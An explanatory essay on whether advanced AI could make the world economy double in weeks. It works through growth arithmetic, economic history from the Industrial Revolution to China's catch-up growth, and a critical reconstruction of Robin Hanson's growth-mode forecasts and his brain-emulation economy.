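# Could the World Economy Double in Weeks? The Historical Record of Growth and the Case Against a Near-Term Explosion

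## What does it mean for an economy to double in weeks?

Economic growth is the increase in the quantity of goods and services that people produce. The world economy has grown by about 3 percent a year since 1900, as Tom Davidson notes in a post for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, so its output doubles every twenty to thirty years. Some economists and technologists think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cut that time to a few years or even months once machines can do most of the work that now needs people. In *Flexible Law Wins*, the economist Robin Hanson suspects that within a century or so the world economy will start doubling every few weeks or less. Many economists doubt that growth will reach even 10 percent a year in the next decade or two.

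An economy doubles when its output doubles. If that took two weeks, for example, the economy would be producing twice as much per day at the end of the fortnight as at the start. A doubling of the growth rate is a much smaller change. If a country's growth rate rises from 2 to 4 percent a year, its output will still take almost eighteen years to double at the new rate. At 3 percent a year, output doubles in about 23 years, and that doubling time would have to halve nine times to reach about two and a half weeks.

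### Output, inputs and productivity

Economists usually measure an economy's output by its gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period. Counting only final goods means that statisticians include the value of bread but don't add the flour in it separately. They also leave out most unpaid work. Tim Callen of the International Monetary Fund gives the example in *Gross Domestic Product* of a baker, who adds to GDP by baking a loaf for a customer but not by baking one for family. Growth rates in this debate nearly always refer to "real" GDP, which is adjusted for inflation.

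Gross world product (GWP) is the same measure for the whole planet. The Fund calculates world growth as an average of national growth rates, giving larger economies more weight. In October 2026, it forecast world growth of 3.1 percent for 2026 and 3.4 percent for 2027, after 3.5 percent in 2025, according to the Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). It forecast 2.3 percent growth for the United States in both 2026 and 2027.

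GWP also equals the number of people multiplied by their average income, or output per person, and growth in both has contributed to past doublings. The human population cannot double in weeks, so a doubling that fast would have to come almost entirely from output per person. That depends on the machines people have and how well they use them.

Economists sort the sources of output into labour, capital and a remainder. Labour is the work people do, which statisticians count in hours and sometimes adjust for skill. Capital is the stock of things that help to produce other things over many years. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Office of Productivity and Technology*, includes equipment, buildings, inventories and land, and also software and the results of research; it excludes financial assets such as shares. The remainder is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the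 measured inputs do not explain. In the simplest version, which goes back to the economist Robert Solow,

Q = A × f(K, L)

where Q is output, K capital, L labour and A total factor productivity. To find how fast A grows, statisticians take the growth of output and subtract the growth of each input, weighted by that input's share of income. Suppose capital grows by 3 percent and earns 40 percent of income, while labour grows by 1 percent and earns 60 percent. The inputs then account for 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8 points of growth. If output grew by 3 percent, the other 1.2 points are TFP growth. Better technology is one source of it, but so are better management and the movement of workers and machines to places where they produce more.

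### From growth rates to doubling times

An economy that grows at a constant annual rate g is (1 + g)^t times its original size after t years. Setting that multiple equal to two and solving for t gives

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

where ln is the natural logarithm and g is a fraction, so that 2 percent is 0.02.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Output after 15 years, as a multiple of today's |
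|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.3 |
| 4.7% | 15 years | 2 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 4.2 |
| 16.6% | 4.5 years | 10 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 |
| 100% | 1 year | 32,768 |

The right-hand column matters more than it may seem. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) recommend first estimating how much richer people will be in fifteen years, then working out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time takes growth of only 4.7 percent a year, though it sounds like a great deal. Growth of 16.6 percent a year, which may sound merely strong, makes people ten times as rich in fifteen years and a hundred times as rich in thirty.

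Moll and Imas add that growth would not reach its new rate immediately, and that a slow start raises the rate required afterward. If growth stayed at 2 percent for the first five years, it would have to average about 6 percent a year over the remaining ten for the same doubling, and about 25 percent for the tenfold rise.

Davidson uses the term "explosive growth" for growth of 30 percent a year, roughly ten times the present pace. He illustrates this with the electrification of Britain and the United States, which ran from about 1880 to 1950 and would have taken seven years at ten times the speed.

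Even explosive growth in this sense is far slower than a doubling in weeks. An economy that doubles every two weeks doubles 26 times in a year, which multiplies its output by 2^26, or about 67 million. At that rate, a bakery that made one loaf a day in January would make about 67 million a day by the following January. Doubling every month would still multiply output by 4,096 in a year, but that is about 16,000 times smaller than the result of doubling every two weeks.

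No economy could keep doubling every two weeks for long. After eleven years, output would have grown by a factor larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The claim only makes sense for a short burst, but that would be enough to transform the world. Ten doublings in twenty weeks would raise output about a thousandfold, which takes more than 230 years at 3 percent a year.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

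This arithmetic assumes exponential growth, in which the growth rate is constant and every doubling takes the same amount of time. Some models of economic history instead use hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the size of the economy, so each doubling takes less time than the one before.

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) shows how this can happen with an imaginary economy. The economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to double the labour, capital and skills. If technology stays the same, output also doubles, from 1 to 2. Reinvestment then doubles too, and output continues to 4, 8 and 16, which is ordinary exponential growth.

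If people also invest in technology, it too doubles in the first generation. There are then twice as many inputs, each yielding twice as much, so output rises from 1 to 4. With four times the output to reinvest, every stock grows by four units instead of one, from 2 to 6. Because each stock has tripled, output rises ninefold, to 36. Another round of the same rule multiplies output by 49, to 1,764.

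A hyperbolic curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Suppose an economy takes 16 years to double, then 8, then 4, with each doubling taking half as long as the last. The intervals 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 + … add up to 32 years, so the economy would double infinitely many times before year 32.

| Year | Exponential, doubling every 16 years | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 | 2 | 2 |
| 24 | 2.8 | 4 |
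| 28 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 30 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 31 | 3.8 | 32 |
| 32 | 4 | infinite |

An observer who saw only the start and end of the first sixteen years could not tell the two economies apart. In the hyperbolic one, each doubling takes half the remaining time, so the doubling time falls to two weeks only when four weeks are left. Doublings in weeks therefore occur only at the very end of the curve, where it is least believable. Roodman quotes Solow's joke that it is one thing for a quantity to pass any bound eventually and another for it to "exceed any stated bound before Christmas". Roodman also points out that real innovations take time to spread and that these lags rule out infinite output, though they do not rule out very large output.

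### GDP, physical output and a single industry

It also matters what is doubling, because a single company can briefly grow at about this pace. Axios' *Anthropic's unprecedented growth* (2026) reports that the annualised revenue of Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion in early April 2026, doubling about every eight weeks. The doubling time then lengthened to around seven months, as annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May, by Anthropic's figure, to $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

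Growth of this kind barely changes world output. Roodman puts world output in 2019 at $74 trillion in 1990 dollars, and $81 billion is about a tenth of one percent of that. Revenue also overstates the contribution, because GDP counts only the value a firm adds to what it buys from others, and an AI company buys a great deal of computing.

Real consumption makes up most of GDP. The economist Philip Trammell (2026) explains in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that its growth rate is the average of the growth rates of all goods, weighted by their shares of spending. If a good takes 20 percent of spending, a 1 percent rise in its quantity adds 0.2 percent to the total. An industry of that size would have to grow sixfold at unchanged prices to double the whole economy if nothing else grew. But a good that suddenly becomes six times as plentiful normally becomes much cheaper, and its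 share of spending may shrink just as its quantity rises. John Wentworth concludes in *What do GDP growth curves really mean?* that real GDP growth mostly tracks the goods that technology has not revolutionised.

Doubling can also refer to physical output. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* argues that once robots build robots, the world's supply of physical labour could eventually double in days or weeks. This claim is about productive capacity. Whether GDP would also double depends on what people want to buy and whether the robots can make it.

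In an interview with the research institute Epoch AI, Trammell imagines an economy whose only consumer good is the horse. People ride horses, drink their milk and use their hides. Any ordinary index of consumption doubles when the number of horses doubles, and goes to infinity if the number of horses does. Yet people with unlimited horses would still live worse than a middle-class American does today. Measured output would have grown explosively even though prosperity had reached a limit.

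Measured growth can also fall while people become better off. In another of Trammell's examples, an economy produces only food, and output grows by 5 percent a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows by 1 percent a year. As food becomes abundant, people spend more and more of their income on music, and measured growth falls from 5 percent towards 1 percent, even though nobody has lost any food and everybody now has music too. Trammell concludes that self-copying, general-purpose robots could bring an explosion of prosperity without an explosion of GDP, or the reverse.

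This makes GDP an awkward measure of very large changes, but most forecasts are still stated in GDP. If the number of robots in a warehouse doubled in weeks, that would not confirm a forecast that the world economy will do the same.

### Possible ever, and likely soon

People often confuse the question of whether an economy could ever double in weeks with the question of whether anything like that is likely in the next decade or two.

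A person can consistently believe that explosive growth is possible in theory and that it won't happen soon. Moll and Imas find nothing in standard growth theory that keeps growth in single digits, and they say the economy could in theory double every year at some point in the 2030s. But they consider rates above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years. They think 4 to 5 percent is a more reasonable baseline, compared with about 2 percent now in the advanced economies, and they don't argue about 2080 or 2100. Some AI developers expect far faster growth in the next ten to fifteen years, so their dispute with Moll and Imas is mainly about timing.

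Trammell's two answers are far apart. If machines did everything, the middle half of his estimates for the eventual peak of growth would range from ten times to a trillion times today's rate. But he also finds it entirely plausible that slow adoption and internationally coordinated regulation would hold growth back a great deal for two or three decades.

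## How fast have economies grown, and how suddenly did growth speed up?

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. *The Facts of Economic Growth* puts it at around $3,000 in 1870 and more than $50,000 in 2014, nearly a seventeenfold rise. Economists often use the United States to represent the technological frontier, the countries that already use the best methods available and can get much richer only by finding better ones.

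Growth varied from year to year. The Great Depression and the rebound during and after the Second World War stand out in a chart discussed in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). But incomes returned to the same trend, and no invention moved them off it for long. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) observes that growth stayed at 2 percent through the arrival of electricity, engines, semiconductors, the internet and smartphones. A single technology can still affect growth for a few years. The Cambridge economist Diane Coyle writes in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) that broadband raised US growth by roughly a percentage point in the late 1990s.

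Jones suggests that these inventions may have kept growth from slowing down. If so, AI could be the latest of them and hold growth at 2 percent for a while longer. In an earlier paper, *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, Jones (2023) finds that US growth since the 1950s came partly from rising education and a rising rate of investment in new ideas, neither of which can rise forever. Steady growth may therefore be the sum of several temporary boosts. Jones still thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth.

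The 2 percent figure applies to income per person since about 1870. The average since 1800 is 1.76 percent, according to the blog Nintil. Total output grew faster than income per person because the population also grew. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) notes that US population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s. Total US output therefore grows more slowly today than it did for much of the nineteenth century.

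### The Industrial Revolution in Britain

The best-documented case of a lasting speed-up is Britain's Industrial Revolution, the move towards factories and steam power that began in the eighteenth century. Historians once thought it was abrupt. In 1962, Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that output per person grew more than three times as fast after 1785 as it had earlier in the century, according to E. A. Wrigley's *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution* (2003).

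Nobody measured Britain's national output in the eighteenth century, so Deane and Cole inferred it from other records. Knick Harley, in a review essay on their *British Economic Growth, 1688-1959*, explains that population figures supplied the main trend for farming and services, which made up nearly three-quarters of the index in 1700. For the larger export industries, Deane and Cole used the official values of imports and exports. Their index sped up in the 1780s and 1790s because foreign trade did. Their figures for individual industries don't match the index well. Textile output rose by only a third between 1770 and 1800, while the manufacturing index more than doubled.

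Harley and Nicholas Crafts later lowered the growth estimates. Deane and Cole had estimated that output per person rose by 87 percent between 1760 and 1831, and Crafts cut this to 29 percent, or about 0.35 percent a year. Estimates of output in the mid-nineteenth century barely changed, so slower growth meant that Britain must have started out richer. Wrigley calculated that the revision makes the economy of 1760 about 60 percent larger than Deane and Cole supposed.

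*The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2019) compares the growth rates historians used in the early 1980s, which still relied on Deane and Cole for the early decades, with newer estimates. The two sets cover slightly different periods, and the older rate of 1.1 percent is an average for 1761 to 1800.

| Period | Total output per year, older estimate | Total output per year, newer estimate | Output per hour worked, newer estimate | Doubling time of total output, newer estimate |
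|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | – | 0.67% | 0.25% | 104 years |
| 1760–1780 | 1.1% | 0.85% | −0.01% | 82 years |
| 1780–1800 | 1.1% | 1.48% | 0.46% | 47 years |
| 1800–1830 | 2.7% | 1.62% | 0.29% | 43 years |
| 1830–1856 | 2.5% | 2.36% | 1.11% | 30 years |
| 1856–1873 | 2.2% | 2.38% | 2.06% | 29 years |

In the older figures, growth more than doubles around 1800. In the newer figures, it rises over about a century to three and a half times its starting rate. Even at that rate, the British economy took thirty years to double. The new machines affected only a small part of the economy at first. Crafts estimates that steam power added less than 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1760 and 1830.

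Crafts and Mills (2017), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, fitted trends to the newer figures to separate lasting changes from good and bad years. In their preferred model, the growth of total output peaks in 1857, at 2.27 percent a year. For output per person they used straight segments, with growth of 0.27 percent a year from 1707 to 1822 and 1.03 percent afterwards. This method makes the change in 1822 look sudden, because growth can change only where two segments meet. Crafts and Mills first chose the meeting points by eye, then checked nearby dates. In a smoother curve fitted to the same data, growth rises gradually to about 1.25 percent a year in the mid-1800s.

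Much of the extra output came from population growth. Between the 1800s and the 1850s, British output grew by 2.08 percent a year and population by 1.34 percent, according to Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*. Output per person therefore grew by 0.74 percent a year, no faster than in the half-century after the Black Death, when the survivors had more land each. Broadberry thinks the larger change was that years of falling income became rarer and milder, so Britain stopped losing its gains.

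Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, worked from wages and population, which they consider among the best-measured series over so long a period. On a fixed amount of land, each extra worker adds less than the one before, so a larger population should mean lower wages. In its simplest form, their model is

W = (1 − α) × A × (Z / L)^α

where W is the real wage, A is productivity, Z is land, L is the number of workers and α measures how strongly crowding lowers wages. The Black Death helps to pin down α, because it cut the population sharply for reasons that had little to do with productivity. If wages later rise by more than the change in population can explain, A must have risen.

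By this method, English productivity did not grow before 1600. It grew by about 2 percent per decade from 1600 to 1800 and by about 5 percent per decade, or only half a percent a year, from 1810 to 1860. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute much of the faster output growth of the Industrial Revolution to the shrinking importance of land. Steam engines ran on coal, so energy no longer depended on fields and forests, and the economy could add workers and machines without crowding the land as much. When they leave this change out of the model, productivity appears to jump far more sharply around 1810. This is a loose precedent for the idea that AI could speed up growth by loosening another limit, the number of workers.

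Some historians see a sharper break. Gregory Clark, who starts from incomes instead of output, estimates that English incomes at the time of the Industrial Revolution were no higher than four centuries earlier. But even in the old account of a take-off, British output grew by less than 3 percent a year.

### Catch-up growth

Countries that industrialised later did so faster. Wrigley reports Crafts's estimate that average income in continental European countries rose from $400 to $550, in 1970 dollars, in about a third of the time it took in Britain. This is catch-up growth, which happens because a poorer country can buy machines and copy methods that others spent decades developing.

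Western Europe also grew rapidly after the Second World War. According to Crafts, output per hour worked grew by 5.8 percent a year in West Germany between 1950 and 1973, compared with 4.8 percent in France and 3.7 percent in Britain. An hour of work in West Germany produced 30 percent less than one in Britain in 1950, but 12 percent more in 1973. West Germany and France had three sources of fast growth, none of which could last indefinitely. They had started further behind the United States than Britain had, so they had more to copy. They had war damage to repair, which can bring quick returns where people still have the skills to use a rebuilt factory. They also had many farm workers who could move to more productive jobs. According to Broadberry, agriculture employed 24 percent of German workers in 1950 and 7 percent in 1973, while in Britain it employed only 5 percent in 1950.

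The East Asian economies started further behind and grew faster still. These are rounded figures, based on official national accounts:

| Economy | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | mid-1950s to 1973 | about 9% | 8 years |
| South Korea | early 1960s to mid-1990s | about 9% | 8 years |
| China | 1978 to about 2010 | about 10% | 7 years |

Some economists think that the Chinese figures are a percentage point or more too high. Coyle likens an "extreme" AI scenario from Anthropic, with growth of 15.4 percent a year, to China's pace over a quarter of a century, but the comparison is loose. Over 25 years, growth of 15.4 percent would multiply output by about 36, and growth of 10 percent by about 11. Since its reforms began, China has reached 15 percent in a single year, 1984, but its average has been far lower.

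All three countries invested an unusually large share of their output, moved huge numbers of people from farms to factories and cities, and sold goods to richer countries. Growth slowed as they caught up. Japan's growth rate fell by about half after 1973, and China's official rate was down to about 5 percent by the mid-2020s. Roodman treats this kind of growth as transitional because it slows as countries catch up.

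A country at the technological frontier has nobody to copy and few farm workers left to move into other jobs. In the United States, for example, agriculture employed only 1.5 percent of workers in 2005. AI could in principle create a new backlog of unused ideas if it invented things faster than firms adopted them. The East Asian cases would then be a rough guide to how quickly an economy can absorb methods that already exist. Even with decades of foreign technology to draw on, the fastest large economies took about seven years to double. But they relied on people to build the factories and learn the work, and capable robots might do both faster.

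### Wars and oil fields

Economies have grown faster than this only in unusual circumstances. US real GDP rose by 17 to 19 percent in each year from 1941 to 1943, so the economy grew by more than 60 percent in three years. This is the most striking case of very fast growth at the frontier, and new technology was not the main cause. In 1940, about one American worker in seven had no job, and many factories had spare capacity after the Depression. The government then bought as many weapons and supplies as factories could make. People worked longer hours, and millions of women took paid jobs.

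Growth slowed once most of the spare workers and machines were in use, and output fell by more than a tenth in 1946, when military orders collapsed. AI could add as much labour as wartime mobilisation did, or more. But the wartime economy also had idle factories for its new workers, while a frontier economy near full capacity would first have to build more factories.

Small oil producers have had the highest national growth rates. Equatorial Guinea's output rose by about 150 percent in 1997, by World Bank figures, a rate that doubles output in about nine months. Guyana, a country of roughly 800,000 people, began producing oil at the end of 2019. Its output grew by more than 60 percent in 2022 and was about five times as large in 2024 as in 2019. Growth averaged about 40 percent a year over those five years, well above Davidson's threshold for explosive growth.

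Guyana could grow this fast because its economy was small compared with the rest of the world's. Foreign companies brought in the money, engineers and production ships, and foreign buyers took the oil. GDP also counts all the oil that companies pump in Guyana, even though part of the profit goes abroad. A single oil field can't have the same effect on an economy as large as that of the United States or China, and the world as a whole can't import equipment from outside.

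### What a missing precedent can prove

The highest growth rate that any large economy has sustained for decades is about 10 percent a year, and that was during catch-up. Explosive growth of 30 percent a year would be three times as fast. An economy that doubled every two weeks would double nearly 200 times as often as China's did.

Sceptics rely heavily on this gap. *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that world growth of 30 percent would be unprecedented because it would require massive increases in the consumption of food, energy, housing and everything else. The historical record supports some scepticism. Dozens of governments with access to electricity, computers and the internet have had strong reasons to make their economies grow as fast as possible. If ordinary investment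 and good policy could produce 30 percent growth, some large country would probably have come closer to it by now.

But an unprecedented growth rate can still be possible. World output per person grew by perhaps 0.15 percent a year between 1500 and 1800 and by about 2 percent a year in the twentieth century, according to *The Reality of Economic Growth*. An economist in 1800 who relied on precedent would have ruled out the growth of the next two centuries. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, accepts that output per person at the economic frontier has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, but points out that world growth sped up a great deal over the past ten thousand years.

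Economists also lack a simple explanation for the steady 2 percent growth. Roodman shows that standard growth models produce steady growth essentially only when the modeller assumes it, by fixing the growth rate of some input from outside the model. Without a good theory of why growth has been constant, he finds it hard to rule out that the past two centuries are a temporary phase. That phase could end in either slower or faster growth.

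The strength of this evidence also depends on whether AI assists workers or replaces them. Every economy in this record needed people for most of its work, and none could increase its workforce by more than a few percent a year for long. If AI mainly makes people more productive, as electricity and computers did, 150 years of steady growth is a good reason to expect similar growth in the future. It is much weaker evidence if AI can replace people, because an economy could then expand its workforce by building more AI systems.

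## Where does the figure of a few weeks come from?

The idea that the world economy might double every few weeks comes mainly from a calculation by Robin Hanson of George Mason University. Hanson divides two million years of human history into a few growth modes, long periods in which output grew at a steady rate, with enormous jumps in that rate between them. Growth at the frontier looks steady over the past 150 years, so the jumps appear only in the longer record. Hanson then estimates how fast the economy would grow in the next mode if it sped growth up by as much as the earlier ones did.

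In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message to an email list, Hanson (1998) put the next doubling time at between one month and four years. He then worked the idea out in full in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998), which he kept revising. The figures below come from his web text of May 2000, which gives a preferred estimate of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In the abstract of the December version, Hanson (2000) wrote that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode with a doubling time in days, not years.

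### Two million years in 54 numbers

Hanson started from a world output series that the economic historian Brad De Long had built from population estimates. Near subsistence, population grows faster when incomes are a little higher, so De Long inferred income per person from population growth and multiplied it by population to get world output. Hanson kept De Long's figures from 10,000 BC onwards and replaced those for earlier dates with two newer population estimates, of about ten thousand people in 2,000,000 BC and half a million in 750,000 BC. Only those two of the series' 54 points are from before 10,000 BC.

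He also estimated a growth rate for the time before any human economy, using the size of animal brains. The mass of the largest animal has doubled about every 70 million years since animals became common in the fossil record. The ratio of brain size to the 2/3 power of body mass has doubled about every 50 million years. Together these rates give (2/3)/70 + 1/50 = 0.0295 doublings of brain size per million years, or one doubling every 34 million years.

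Hanson's simpler model of the output series is a sum of exponentials:

W = c₁ × 2^(t/T₁) + c₂ × 2^(t/T₂) + …

where W is world output, t is time, each T is the doubling time of one mode and each c sets how large that mode is at the start. A slow mode dominates at first because it starts out larger. A fast mode is too small to notice for a long time, then overtakes it. Hanson chose the values that brought the logarithm of W closest to the data. The best fit has four terms, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years, and an average error of 1.8 percent. The best hyperbolic curve has an average error of 10 percent and reaches infinity in 2004.

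The term with a 58-year doubling time matches no obvious period of history. It seems to be there only because growth sped up more gradually after 1700 than a sum of two exponentials allows. Hanson therefore tried a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula, which economists normally use to combine inputs such as labour and capital:

C(x, y) = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the old mode, y is the new one, and a controls how abruptly the economy shifts from one to the other. If a equals one, output is the sum of the two. If a is very large, output equals whichever mode is larger, so the growth rate jumps as soon as the new mode overtakes the old. The closer a is to zero, the longer the transition takes.

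The fitted value of *a* is 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, which means the change was abrupt. Hanson attributes this to farmers and hunters competing for the same land and labour, so that one way of life replaced the other. For the change from farming to industry, *a* is only 0.094, which means a more gradual change. He suggests that farming and industry helped each other, since better farming freed workers for factories and factories supplied better tools to farms.

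| Mode | Doubling time in the CES model | Became the largest mode | Speed-up over the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size | 34 million years | – | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 152 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 144 times |

The last date follows from the small value of a, though it may look like an error in a paper from 2000. In the CES model, the growth rate at any moment is a weighted average of the old mode's rate and the new one's. In Hanson's fit, the world was still about halfway between farming and industry at the end of the twentieth century, which is why output was doubling roughly every 15 years rather than every 6.3.

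### Dividing by the past speed-ups

To extrapolate, Hanson assumed that the next speed-up would be about as large as one of the earlier ones. Industry's doubling time of 6.3 years is about 329 weeks:

- 329 / 152 = 2.2 weeks
- 329 / 246 = 1.3 weeks
- 329 / 144 = 2.3 weeks

Hanson's own list has 2.1 instead of 2.2, presumably because he divided unrounded figures. He called the result a "remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

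The sum of exponentials gives a much wider range. It splits the rise of industry into two smaller steps, so its speed-ups are about 147, 274, 15 and 4 times. Dividing its 15-year doubling time by these gives 0.1, 0.05, 1 and 4 years, so the next doubling time could be anything from under three weeks to four years. The precision of the famous figure depends on Hanson's preference for the CES model, which has the same number of adjustable parameters and a total squared error only 8.5 percent smaller.

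To date the next jump, Hanson assumed that each mode multiplies output by a similar amount before another takes over. Hunting accounted for 8.9 doublings of output and farming for 7.6. Industry had contributed more than 9.2 by 2000, so the same pattern would have put the next jump in 1976 or 1996. If industry lasts for 16 doublings, as brain growth did, the date is 2072. A different way of counting doublings gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. Hanson settled on "within the next century". *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) had separately used investment trends to argue that fast growth might begin in roughly another century and a half.

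He also worked out what a jump to a 2.3-week doubling time would look like if it were as gradual, in the CES sense, as the Industrial Revolution. In his example, people first notice the change in 2041, when it raises the annual growth rate by 6 percent (for example, from 4 percent to 4.24 percent). In 2040 the effect is less than 0.4 percent. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did between two million BC and 2040.

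Hanson suggests that such growth hasn't happened already because a new mode may need an economy of a certain size, density or level of technology before it can start. Farming and industry would each have been impossible in the much smaller economies that came before them. He also expects the new mode to grow at roughly its eventual speed on a small scale well before it affects total output. For instance, the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took around a century to double.

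By that reasoning, a growth mode that doubles every two weeks might already be visible as a tiny, fast-growing activity. Hanson's candidate in 2000 was computer hardware, but it had been doubling every one to two years, which is dozens of times slower. Fast-growing activities are also common, and as he says, nearly all of them slow down once the size of the whole economy limits them. Anthropic's revenue, for example, was doubling every eight weeks in early 2026 but slowed within months.

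### Does the pattern hold up?

Hanson tested both models by fitting them to data up to 1900 and forecasting the next hundred years. World output grew 37-fold between 1900 and 2000. The sum of exponentials forecast 35-fold growth. The CES model forecast only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put industry's takeover in 2060 instead of 2020. But its estimate of industry's doubling time was 6.4 years, almost the same as with the full data. Hanson concluded that the method is better at estimating growth rates than dates.

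By 1900 the industrial mode was already under way, so this tests how well the models continue an existing mode, not whether they can anticipate the speed of a new one. We can test that by imagining someone making Hanson's calculation just before the Industrial Revolution, with his estimates for brains, hunting and farming. Dividing farming's doubling time of 909 years by the two earlier speed-ups, 152 and 246, gives forecasts of 6.0 and 3.7 years. The forecast of a huge speed-up would have been correct, but in Hanson's own series, output took an average of 19 years to double in the twentieth century, three to five times as long as forecast.

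The extrapolation also relies on only three speed-ups, and the one between brains and hunting compares the size of an organ with the output of an economy. Leaving it out doesn't change the range, since the other two give 1.3 and 2.3 weeks, but it greatly reduces what anyone can infer. If the logarithms of the speed-ups come from a single bell curve, a standard 95 percent prediction interval for the next doubling time runs from about three days to eight weeks with all three speed-ups, but from under an hour to twelve years with two. Two speed-ups may be similar by chance, so they are almost no evidence of how different the next one could be.

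These intervals still assume that growth modes follow a pattern. *A note on historical economic growth*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, finds no very strong reason to think they do, but still treats Hanson's extrapolation as a reasonable best guess. In a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a reader points out that Hanson, like nearly everyone else who has fitted curves to this history, never deals systematically with how to measure the quality of a fit. Without that, it is hard to know whether an 8.5 percent smaller error is a good reason to prefer one model to another.

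The 6.3-year doubling time is the weakest of the inputs. It implies growth of 11.6 percent a year, which the world economy has never reached. Even China averaged only about 10 percent during its decades of catch-up growth. In the CES model, the world is still approaching this rate, so growth should have kept rising after 2000. Hanson's fitted values imply that output should have grown by about 5.4 percent a year between 2000 and 2019, becoming 2.7 times as large. It only doubled, growing by 3.7 percent a year, which is also the twentieth-century average in his series. For 2026, the model gives growth of close to 6 percent, while the International Monetary Fund forecast 3.1 percent.

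A simpler explanation for the slow rise in world growth may be that industry spread from Britain to other countries one after another. If so, the countries that industrialised early should show how fast economies grow once the industrial mode has fully arrived. The United States has had modern industry for well over a century, and at its forecast growth of 2.3 percent a year, its output would take about thirty years to double.

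If we use the recent doubling time of 19 years instead of 6.3, industry grows only 48 times as fast as farming did, and the three speed-ups give doubling times of 4, 7 and 21 weeks. This changes Hanson's forecast from "a couple of weeks" to one to five months, which is still extremely fast, and the jump itself remains an assumption.

Hanson expected readers to find the conclusion absurd. He argued that similar forecasts before the earlier transitions would have seemed just as fantastic. In 1500, world output took about nine centuries to double, and a farmer would have had little reason to believe that it would one day double within a childhood. This is a good reply to anyone who rejects the forecast only because it sounds strange. But most strange forecasts are wrong, and the earlier surprises don't show that another is coming.

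### An economy of copied minds

A ratio between growth rates doesn't explain what would make an economy grow so fast. In "Economics Of The Singularity", a 2008 article in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, Hanson argued that only something that replaced or greatly improved human labour could cause a jump in growth on the scale of those brought by farming and industry, because about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages. Improving any one small sector could not be enough. Even a revolution in manufacturing would affect less than 10 percent of US output.

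Hanson thought the most likely way to build a machine with human-level intelligence within a century was whole brain emulation. Engineers would scan a human brain in enough detail to record the type and position of every part of every neuron. They would combine the scan with models of how each kind of part turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and run the result on a computer. If the scan and the models were accurate enough, the program would behave as the original person does, even if nobody understood how intelligence works. The first emulation might cost billions of dollars, but Hanson guessed that the millionth copy might cost only thousands.

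Machines have taken over tasks for centuries without causing explosive growth. Hanson explains why emulations could be different by comparing tasks to a landscape, in which the land is the tasks people do best and the sea is the tasks machines do best. The water rises as machines improve. So far it has covered a little land at a time, and cheaper machines have usually made the remaining human tasks more valuable. Cars, for instance, lowered the pay of saddle makers and stable hands but raised that of machinists and designers. Emulations would be roughly as good as people at most tasks, so much of the land would be a wide plateau at nearly the same height, and a small further rise would flood it almost all at once.

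Growth would then speed up for three reasons. Factories could make workers much faster than people can raise and educate children, which Hanson thinks could by itself double or quadruple the growth rate. The cost of a worker would fall as fast as the cost of computing. And faster growth would provide more resources for improving computers, which would make workers even cheaper.

Hanson's picture of daily life in this economy is bleak in places. Investors would copy the most productive minds, so the workforce might consist of trillions of copies of a few very docile people. Because copies would multiply faster than output, their wages would fall until they barely covered computing hardware, energy and the rent on a tiny body. Hardly any human could live on such wages, but people who owned land or shares in the right businesses would see their wealth grow about as fast as the economy.

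In the same article, Hanson gives the new doubling time as "a week to a month". He speeds up an economy that doubles every 15 years by 60 to 250 times, but that gives 3 to 13 weeks. Starting from the fitted 6.3 years gives a range closer to his. Hanson wrote on his blog that the magazine's opening, in which he "expects" a break more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions, was too bold. His last draft had said that a break "may" come and that it might be just as dramatic as those two.

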